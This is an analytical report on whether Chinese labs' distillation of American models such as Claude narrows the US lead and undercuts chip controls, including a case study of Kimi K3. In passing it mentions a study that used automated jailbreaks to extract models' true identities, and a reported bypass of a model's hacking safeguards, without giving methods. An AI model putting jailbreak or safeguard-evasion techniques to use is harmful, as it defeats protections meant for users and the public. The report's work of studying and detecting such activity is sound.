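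Lambert's objection is mostly practical. A large training run can involve 20 million to 40 million attempts, and he says having a model like Claude Fable grade them all would be "insanely expensive". It would also be slow, because the chips doing the training would have to wait for grades from a busy American server. Florian Brand, who works on open models at the company Prime Intellect, adds that a grader should ideally run on the same chips as the training. Lambert also thinks a smaller grader that the lab built for the purpose might do just as well.

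Expense may be the weakest of these objections. Suppose each attempt is 10,000 tokens long and the lab pays $3 for every million tokens the grader reads. Grading 20 million to 40 million attempts would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, plus the cost of writing the grades. Attempts ten times as long would cost $6 million to $12 million, and the best models cost more per token. That is a lot to spend on grading, but a lab spending hundreds of millions on a model could afford it.

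The number of requests is a bigger problem for Thompson's argument. If Claude graded each attempt in a separate request, a single training run would take more exchanges than Anthropic attributed to all three labs together in February. DeepSeek, the lab Anthropic accused of using Claude as a grader, made about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of what such a run would need. Lambert had already written in Interconnects that DeepSeek was very unlikely to have graded a live training run this way.

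But a lab could instead use Claude to train a grader and then run the grader on its own chips, which takes far fewer exchanges. DeepSeek trained one of R1's graders on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers that its own V3 model had judged. An operation of 150,000 exchanges would be about the right size for a similar project. So Thompson could be right that American models help with grading, even if no Chinese lab has ever connected Claude to a full training run.

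It is unclear how much a better grader would help. DeepSeek found that when it trained R1 for too long on another model's grades, the grades rose while R1's coding got worse. It therefore used such grades only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. A better grader might be harder to exploit, and might help most with tasks such as writing, where software can't check the answer.

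### A stronger teacher is often no better

Experiments have repeatedly found that the best model is not necessarily the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that, across a range of teachers and students, teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. R1 did poorly as a teacher for a student with 3 billion parameters. Teachers from an unfamiliar family of models also tended to do worse, perhaps because their style of reasoning was harder for students to absorb.

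*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers similar evidence. In its coding and mathematics tests, a teacher's closeness to the student mattered more than its strength. The researchers also tried to bring a 9-billion-parameter student closer to a stronger teacher by first training it on 1,110 of that teacher's solutions. In one version of the experiment, the student scored 7.58 before further coaching from the same teacher and 7.05 afterward, a difference well within the margin of error.

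*Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, reports that the weaker of two Mistral models was the better teacher in pre-training, but a stronger model helped more in post-training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also finds that a weak teacher can improve a stronger student in pre-training. Illicit distillation mostly serves post-training, where Mistral benefited from the stronger teacher.

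Quality sometimes clearly matters. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares two teachers of the same size for students with under a billion parameters. The teacher that reasons before answering improved its student's summaries by 18.7 points, while the other made no clear difference. However, the reasoning teacher's students were less faithful to the text on a small set of short articles.

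Nobody has a good explanation for the overall pattern. Lambert says that the best open dataset of worked reasoning still relies on QwQ-32B, a very old model by AI standards. He isn't sure that even full reasoning traces from Claude would make his team's Olmo model smarter. One of his guesses is that the base models have already been trained on so much material from Qwen models that training them on a different model's answers works poorly.

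These findings weaken the assumption that access to the newest American model brings the largest gain. They don't show that Claude is a poor teacher for Kimi, because most of the experiments used students far weaker than their teachers. A leading Chinese model is much closer to Claude in ability than a 3-billion-parameter model is to R1. If students learn most from teachers close to their own ability, the strongest Chinese labs may be among the best placed to learn from Claude.

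Lambert and Brand also argue against giving distillation too much credit. Developers can freely distil Chinese open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi, whose reasoning is fully visible. If distillation were enough to make a model that good, many developers would have caught up by now. But most of those developers also lack a large base model and the chips to train one. The argument shows that distillation isn't sufficient, but distillation could still be valuable to a lab that has everything else it needs.

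### How many tokens the labs collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, so any estimate of tokens depends on a guess about how long each exchange was. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, DeepSeek reports that R1's fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

| Lab | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Size relative to R1's fine-tuning set |
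|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion to 325 billion | 30 to 75 times as large |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion to 85 billion | 8 to 20 times as large |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 times as large |

Even MiniMax's total is less than 100 times the size of R1's set. CNAS said each lab's share would exceed that set by "orders of magnitude", which implies a factor of at least 100. CNAS's own, higher estimate of the set's size would make the ratios even smaller.

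The usable amount was probably lower. When a model works through a long task, each new request usually resends the earlier conversation, so a token count includes the same text many times. A careful lab also discards a lot of the output, as DeepSeek did with R1's incorrect solutions. Lambert says much distillation involves using many tokens to get a few good ones.

The amount of training data is a poor guide to how much a model gains, which depends on whether the examples teach it something it can't yet do. Li and colleagues got small gains from about 500 answers, while Gudibande and colleagues got no general improvement from 150 million tokens. In an experiment mentioned in the survey, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on just 920 distilled examples outperformed several others trained by reinforcement learning alone.

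Volume could matter more for the largest operations. If exchanges were as long as Lambert supposes, the 151 million that Anthropic later attributed to one Alibaba operation would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. That operation would begin to approach the enormous imitation set that Gudibande and colleagues thought a general copy would need. But the exchanges may have been much shorter, and nobody has published their length.

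### How much computing distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by "several times". This is the best-known attempt to quantify the overall gain, but none of the three pieces of evidence behind it closely resembles the case of a Chinese lab distilling Claude.

The first is the set of models trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared them with models that had reached the same scores through more pre-training. Distillation cut the computing needed by several times on graduate-level science questions and by multiple orders of magnitude on the easier mathematics test. Epoch AI finds the difference between the two results suspicious and warns against relying on single tests. A lab that wants one narrow skill might save a great deal of computing, but its model wouldn't become much better at everything else.

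The second is Olmo 3, which used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 on seven tests and lost on nine, including the science questions, where it scored 57.5% to Qwen 3's 67.3%. Epoch AI's statement that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple tests is therefore true but generous. Because the Olmo team also chose its data very carefully, Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

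That saving leaves out the computing needed to make the synthetic data. Lambert says his team used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer and donated cloud credits to produce it. Training the model took about 1.4 million GPU-hours (56 days on 1,024 chips). The hours aren't strictly comparable because the chips were not all alike, but producing the data may have taken as much computing as training on it. When a lab distils Claude, Anthropic does the computing that produces the data.

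The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. They do almost as well in many comparisons, but worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI distils its own models with full access to their probabilities and hidden reasoning, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could expect.

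A several-fold saving is therefore plausible for a lab with good access to the teacher model, but looks optimistic for one working through false accounts. The saving is on the cost of matching an existing model's ability. Epoch AI adds that American companies could limit the gain by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

Lambert has come closest to estimating how much time another model's answers save. He thinks Chinese labs gain "a few months on a specific domain" when they use American models' answers to get started in it. In core areas such as mathematics and coding, he thinks they face the same slow work as everyone else, inventing problems hard enough for their models to learn from.

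## Whether distillation shrinks the American lead and weakens chip controls

Lambert's estimate of a few months in a specific domain applies to a single lab. How much this matters to the United States depends on how large the American lead is and how much of it Chinese labs would have closed without distillation.

### How far Chinese models trail

The longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison are from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the past year.

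A later comparison by Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap is a fair guide to China's position because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight. In April, for instance, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. But the two averages cover different years and different groups of models, so the fall from seven months to four doesn't mean that China gained three months.

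The newest figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when a company published the weights of a model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days.

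A model's lag is therefore smallest on its release day. The lag also depends on the starting date. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, before publishing the weights, and counting from that date would cut the lag to 52 days.

Some estimates of the American lead are higher. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put it at six to nine months. Kyle Chan, whose analysis the Brookings Institution also published, told the House Select Committee on China in April that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more".

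### Why the real gap may be larger

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind the leading models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune their models for a public benchmark, and its questions can end up in training data, but neither happens easily when the questions are kept private.

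The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking and related skills, where the best of them is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. That lag is longer than the general gap and may matter more for national security.

Even a well-maintained benchmark goes out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* groups benchmarks by era and scores each model against the best result of that era. On GPT-4o-era benchmarks, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months earlier, and the older benchmarks measured little of that model's new abilities.

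In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert also says that closed models tend to be more robust and useful in everyday use than open ones with similar scores. He is surprised that their margin hasn't grown, given how much more computing power the closed labs have.

These comparisons all use publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This applies to both Chinese and American labs, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

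### Many causes, one gap

None of these figures shows how much distillation narrowed the gap. Without Claude's answers, a Chinese lab that is four months behind might have been six months behind, or four months and a week. Good engineers, published American research, smuggled chips and a focus on the skills benchmarks test would also narrow the measured gap.

Efficiency research is perhaps the strongest rival explanation. Chan says Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of computing power because of chip controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that such constraints and Beijing's policies have pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability.

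A design called mixture of experts saves computing power by passing each token through only a small part of the model. A version of Qwen 3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses the same design, and its technical report describes further savings, such as doing much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressing what the model keeps in memory about earlier text. These methods save computing power whether or not the training data includes another model's answers.

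Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the March 2025 version of V3 with about a sixth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and V3 scored about 11 points higher. Some of the improvement came from methods that the whole field had learned by then, and some from DeepSeek's own engineering. Some may also have come from answers by OpenAI's models that DeepSeek says were in its web data. The two scores can't show how much each contributed.

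Chinese labs have also had access to more American chips than the rules were meant to allow. Until recently, they could rent them in data centres outside China. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, while the Singapore company was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. A lab that rented thousands of the newest Nvidia chips would build better models than its official chip supply suggests, and an outsider might wrongly attribute the difference to distillation.

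A comparison with American open-weight models doesn't settle the question either. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, nearly three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's lead over Amazon is weak evidence that distilling Claude put it ahead, because the strongest American labs mostly keep their best models closed. Amazon's position therefore shows little about what American labs could achieve without distilling anyone.

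Training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, as CNAS describes, would separate these causes, but outside analysts don't have the materials to do it. Even American companies couldn't easily assemble the distilled data, because a lab can reach GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and each company sees only its own part of the traffic. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and, according to a projection CNAS cites, more than $1 billion by 2027.

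The result might not hold for longer tasks. CNAS expects that using an American model as a grader would have a very different effect on problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than on problems that take 10,000. It suggests more modest studies instead, including controlled experiments at several model sizes and closer attention to what Chinese developers say among themselves.

Anthropic's new defences could provide a rough test of whether distillation shrinks the American lead, because labs that depended on Claude should fall further behind in 2027 if the defences hold. But within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls also tightened the chip rules, issuing a rule in November on renting advanced chips remotely (BIS 2026). If the gap widens in 2027, either change could be the cause.

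### The saving in months: an illustration

A simple calculation with assumed numbers illustrates how much depends on the size of the gain. It measures a lab's progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses it.

An American lab could plausibly use ten times as much computing power as a Chinese lab to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If distillation makes each unit of the Chinese lab's computing power three times as productive, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold.

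To turn this into time, let $g$ be the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year, and $k$ the efficiency gain from distillation. The gain saves as much time as the frontier takes to grow by a factor of $k$:

$$\text{years saved} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With $k = 3$ and $g = 10$, the saving is 0.48 years, or nearly six months.

The value of $g$ is uncertain, but Epoch AI's data give a rough lower figure. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs therefore grew about fourfold a year. Algorithms also improved, so effective compute grew faster. If better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient each year, $g$ would be 10.

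Grok 4 may not be typical of frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and by the same estimates GPT-5 used about an eighth of the computing but scored slightly higher. The table therefore uses both the physical growth rate and the higher assumed one.

| Efficiency gain from distillation ($k$) | What remains of a tenfold gap | Months saved if $g = 4$ | Months saved if $g = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
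| 1.2 | 8.3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.7-fold | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 5-fold | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.3-fold | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2-fold | 13.9 | 8.4 |

Distillation would save a lab a month or two if it makes the lab 20% more efficient, and half a year or more if Epoch AI's guess of "several times" is right. The two sides mostly disagree about $k$, and the table shows why this leads them to such different conclusions about the danger of the same campaigns.

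The observed lag puts some limit on $k$. If $g$ were 10 and only computing power mattered, a lab with a tenth of the American leader's computing power would be 12 months behind. Chinese models have been about four to seven months behind. To get that close, the lab must use its computing power 2.6 to 4.6 times as productively as the leader, counting every advantage it has. If distillation alone supplied a factor of three, it would account for most or all of that gain, leaving little for Chinese engineering, published research or rented chips to explain.

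With $g$ at 4, the same calculation gives a total of 4.5 to 6.3 times, which leaves more room for every factor. The estimate also depends on the tenfold starting gap and on the benchmark lags, which may understate the real lag. If the real lag is eight to ten months, as the private benchmarks suggest, less help is needed to explain the Chinese labs' position, and distillation has probably saved them less time.

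### Whether distillation undercuts chip controls

Chip controls have left China with much less computing power than the United States. Wang estimates that American capacity is about seven times China's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. Both figures compare whole countries, not individual labs or data centres.

The best recent evidence about a single site comes from satellite photographs of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the number of cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they could hold. It estimates the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about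 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has other sites of similar size, so the 7% figure doesn't describe the country as a whole. But it shows how hard it would be for a Chinese company to match the largest American training runs in one place. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Huawei's output is even further behind Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. The gap between the two countries is smaller, partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips and Nvidia sells its chips worldwide.

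In the illustration, a gain from distillation directly offsets a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American computing power to what Chinese firms can use in 2027, from 6 to 12. A twofold efficiency gain from distillation would cancel that increase, so the claim that distillation undercuts the controls is worth taking seriously if $k$ is 2 or more.

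But the controls would still slow the lab down. Without the stricter enforcement, the same distilling lab would face an effective gap of three times instead of six. With $g$ at 10, doubling the chip gap sets a Chinese lab back about 3.6 months whether or not it distils. Someone who looks only at the size of the lead can miss this effect when labs distil, a mistake Anthropic warned about in February.

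### Whether distillation makes chips matter more

Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, because a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects. The lab does need chips, but this training takes far less computing than pre-training. MiniMax's campaign produced an estimated 130 billion to 325 billion tokens. Training on all of them once would take 1% to 2% of the computing needed to pre-train a model of the same size on the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3. Chip controls tight enough to prevent that training would also have prevented the lab from building a base model.

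Reinforcement learning is a more serious constraint, because a lab needs many chips to build on what its model learned from Claude's answers. Distillation and computing power therefore make each other more useful, so depriving a lab of chips also reduces what it gains from distilling.

Running the finished model also takes chips, and the effect of the controls depends on who runs it and where. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. CNAS points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so a customer in Ohio can use a Moonshot model without relying on chips in China. But a Chinese ministry that wants to keep its data in the country does depend on chips there, as does a lab that keeps its best model closed and has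 to serve every customer itself.

Computing power is the part of the American advantage that is hardest to copy. Parrack argues that it is the real American edge and matters more than a few months of research. As AI systems do more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, try more experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. A Chinese lab that distilled Claude perfectly would have an equally good model but could run far fewer copies of it.

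On this view, distillation makes chip controls more important for security, because the number of model copies each side can run matters more once their models are similar. Parrack also considers the objection to the national figure that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American labs split a ninefold advantage equally and China put all its chips into one project, each American lab would have less than twice China's computing power.

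The controls can also encourage distillation, because a lab that can't buy enough chips has more reason to train on answers from another lab's model. The November rule may have this effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company headquartered there. A lab that loses its rented chips can still try to buy access to Claude through a reseller. Stricter chip rules are therefore likely to work better alongside stricter checks on accounts.

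The effect of the rules will depend on enforcement. Rhodium Group also considers a looser policy, in which Chinese firms rent American computing power through the big American cloud companies. Under that policy, the gap falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. Narrowing the gap from seven to three has the same effect in the illustration as a 2.3-fold efficiency gain, so a change in chip policy could help Chinese labs about as much as distillation plausibly does.

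### Whether a follower can overtake

Some trends suggest that Chinese labs might soon catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

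Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a plot of the gap between open and closed models to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. A follower can improve quickly while copying known methods, then slow down as it runs out of methods to copy.

Distillation becomes less useful as a lab catches up, because the student model has less left to learn from the teacher's answers. To pull ahead, a lab needs its own research and enough computing power to test it. A student model can still surpass its teacher in some skills with added reinforcement learning, and a lab that saved months by distilling could use them for original work. So distillation could bring a Chinese lab close to the lead, but it's unlikely to put the lab ahead.

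American labs also keep advancing. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of tasks possible. Lambert thinks closed labs may pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which distillers don't see. But the largest Chinese companies have hundreds of millions of users and could do the same.

If American labs deliberately slowed down, as some of their leaders have proposed for safety reasons, a Chinese lab that relied on distillation would soon have less to copy, while one that relied on its own research would keep going and might overtake them. So if Chinese labs depend heavily on American models, as their accusers claim, an American slowdown would be somewhat safer.

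### What companies gain by withholding their best models

Labs can't distil a model they have no access to, so an American company can delay them by using its best model privately before releasing it. If it waits three months, distillers get the model's answers three months later, while the company can use the model to speed up its own research from the first day. Delaying release protects new abilities better than hiding reasoning traces does, because it withholds the model's answers as well as its reasoning.

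Delaying a model's release keeps its capabilities from Chinese labs only if other companies also delay comparable models. If Anthropic holds back a model and OpenAI releases one of similar ability, Chinese labs can distil OpenAI's. The company that waits also loses sales that would help pay for its next model, so a long delay could slow American progress as well as Chinese.

A company could instead release the model only to customers it has checked, or only through its own service. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic may see little or none of the traffic, because Amazon promises not to share prompts and answers with model developers. Keeping the newest model off such services for a few months would cost less than withholding it from everyone, and would give distillers fewer ways to avoid detection.

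## Kimi K3 as a disputed example

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Six days later, the White House accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, to build it. Most distillation accusations cover months of traffic and several models, but this one involves one source model and one model allegedly built from it, both with known release dates.

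K3 did best in programming. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3's front-end code, which controls how a website looks and responds, to that of every leading American model, including Fable 5. K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that models carry out with software tools, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, which is not a low price.

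In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats every other model the company tested. Some people on social media thought even this ranking was too generous. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, describe the suspicion that Chinese developers train their models to score well on standard tests, and that the models then disappoint in general use.

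### The accusation and the denials

The first official accusation was vague. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that many Chinese models carried "watermarks" from American ones, according to Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. He offered no evidence but mentioned sanctions, MeriTalk reported.

The next day, Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "developed a sophisticated internal platform to conduct large scale distillation against U.S. models" and had used it on Fable. He also said the company had acquired restricted servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026).

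CyberScoop pointed out that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable. Anthropic's February report had at least described the traces that led to Moonshot's senior staff. The September advisory repeated the charge about K3 but gave only a combined count of exchanges for all six firms, so it doesn't show how many answers Moonshot took from Fable. On the day of Kratsios's post, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, Axios reported.

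Moonshot gave its fullest denial a day before Kratsios's post, so it was responding to rumours and not to his accusation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3's improvement came from original architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. The interview appears in 李 (2026), *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, and Moonshot responds to the controversy"). Both claims could be true even if Moonshot had used millions of Claude's answers in post-training.

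Another employee, Randy Xia, replied to Kratsios directly, joking that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record if it had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable came out, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, and a Kimi employee hits back"). China's commerce ministry also rejected the charge, in the Chinese government's first direct response to it, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown's CSET.

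### Looking for the teacher in the student

Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, so anyone with enough chips can run the model and look for signs that it was distilled from other models. There are several ways to do this, and all of them can give misleading results.

The simplest test is to ask the model who made it. A Chinese model that answers "I am Claude, made by Anthropic" may have learned the sentence from Claude's answers. But it may also have learned it from web pages, because people have posted enormous numbers of chatbot conversations online since 2022. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The developer may also have lawfully trained the model on answers from an open-weight model that had itself learned from Claude. A model that doesn't name Claude may still have been distilled from it, since a careful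 distiller can delete every mention of Claude before training.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues, makes this kind of test more systematic. The researchers used automated jailbreaks to get models to contradict their official identities, and counted how often a model claimed to be another developer's. In a second test, they had a model grade how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. Most of the well-known models showed strong signs of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao's result is consistent with ByteDance's ban on distilling rivals' models.

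Lee and colleagues also found that models that had only been through pre-training showed more signs of distillation than finished assistants did, which is a reason to be careful with these scores. If the signs came mainly from fine-tuning on a rival's answers, finished assistants would be expected to show more of them. Chatbot answers in the web text used for pre-training would explain the pattern, although developers also teach a model its proper name during post-training, which would hide some of the evidence. The similarity test is further weakened because two good models will often give similar answers to the same question when both are right.

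A watermark is potentially much better evidence. It is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text as its model generates it. In a simple version, a secret key and the previous few words determine how the possible next tokens are split into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Favoured tokens make up about 50% of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Tom Sander and colleagues, found that this preference was detectable with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

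Detecting such a faint preference takes a lot of text. Suppose 52% of a student's tokens are favoured ones. Over $n$ tokens, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{(0.52-0.50)\sqrt{n}}{0.50} = 0.04\sqrt{n}$$

A 200-token answer gives a $z$ of about 0.6, which is too low to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 tokens, $z$ is 4, and chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in 30,000 tries. K3 is an open-weight model and can supply millions of tokens, so length needn't be an obstacle.

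It is unclear which watermark Bessent meant. Anthropic's marking commitments cover Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, but Fable 5 came out in June. Bessent may have had Gemini in mind, since Google has watermarked its text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic might also have used an undisclosed watermark, or Bessent may have been using "watermark" loosely for models that call themselves Claude.

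Even a genuine watermark wouldn't prove illicit distillation, because marked text also ends up on the public web, where a Chinese lab can collect it without a false account. According to Android Authority, Anthropic says that its key can only give the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text, and that factual passages are marked more lightly because they offer fewer choices of wording. The same is probably true of code and mathematics, the skills that distillers want most. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the key.

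Account records are better evidence than anything in the student model because they can show who asked for the answers. Anthropic had such records in February. For later Kimi models, it could combine both kinds of evidence by using its key to check whether answers sent to suspicious accounts had left a trace in the finished model.

### How long Fable had been available

Many defenders of Moonshot pointed to the timing. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, and Nathan Lambert both argued that Fable had been public for only about two weeks when K3 came out, too little time for it to have affected K3 much.

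The two-week figure is correct for the period just before K3's release, but it leaves out Fable's first launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on June 9 and that the US government imposed export controls on it on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards against hacking. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and since the company couldn't check nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

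| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access for all users | 34 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 15 |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases K3 | 0 |

Fable worked normally during those first days. On June 12, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute, and it kept replying until 6:59 p.m. Pacific time, according to the log in Willison (2026). By mid-June, the researcher Elliot Arledge had also compared Fable with Moonshot's K2.7-Code on a programming benchmark, according to The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*.

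Moonshot could therefore have used Fable for about 18 days in total, starting more than five weeks before it released K3. The suspension stopped anyone from collecting new answers, but a lab could keep training on those it already had.

Three days is enough to collect a lot of text. The campaign that Anthropic described to the Senate in June averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of Lambert's assumption, an operation of that size would collect 6.4 billion tokens a day, more than R1's whole fine-tuning set. The timing therefore doesn't rule out a similar operation by Moonshot in June, but no public evidence shows that one took place.

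### What a late batch of answers could change

Fable's answers came too late to affect most of K3's pre-training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Huang mentioned 20 trillion tokens when he described the efficiency of K3's training, and if that is roughly how much Moonshot used, pre-training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 36 days. Moonshot still had to post-train and test the model after that, so it had almost certainly done most or all of the pre-training before June 9.

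Fine-tuning is much quicker. Training K3 on 20 billion tokens, about what Lambert's team used for Olmo 3, would take a thousandth of the computation, or around nine hours on 1,000 such chips. Even if training a model this large were half as efficient, it would take less than a day.

But fine-tuning comes early in K3's post-training. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the technical report, describes how Moonshot fine-tuned the model, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, and finally distilled these into one. The specialists covered general, agentic and coding work, each at three levels of reasoning effort, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. So Moonshot openly used distillation to make K3, but the teachers in that step were its own models.

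New fine-tuning data helps most when reinforcement learning comes after it, so to get the full benefit of Fable's answers, Moonshot would have had to repeat nearly all of K3's post-training in about five weeks. That seems unlikely, because K3's training and evaluation involved creating 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can practise tasks safely. A short extra round of fine-tuning near the end seems more plausible. It might have taught K3 a better style for web pages, corrected how it used particular tools, or helped with a few kinds of task it had been failing.

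Such a round might show most in front-end code, because people judge web pages partly by taste, which is fairly easy to imitate. K3's first place on a test of this kind is reason for some suspicion, but a lab that had worked hard on web design by itself would get the same result.

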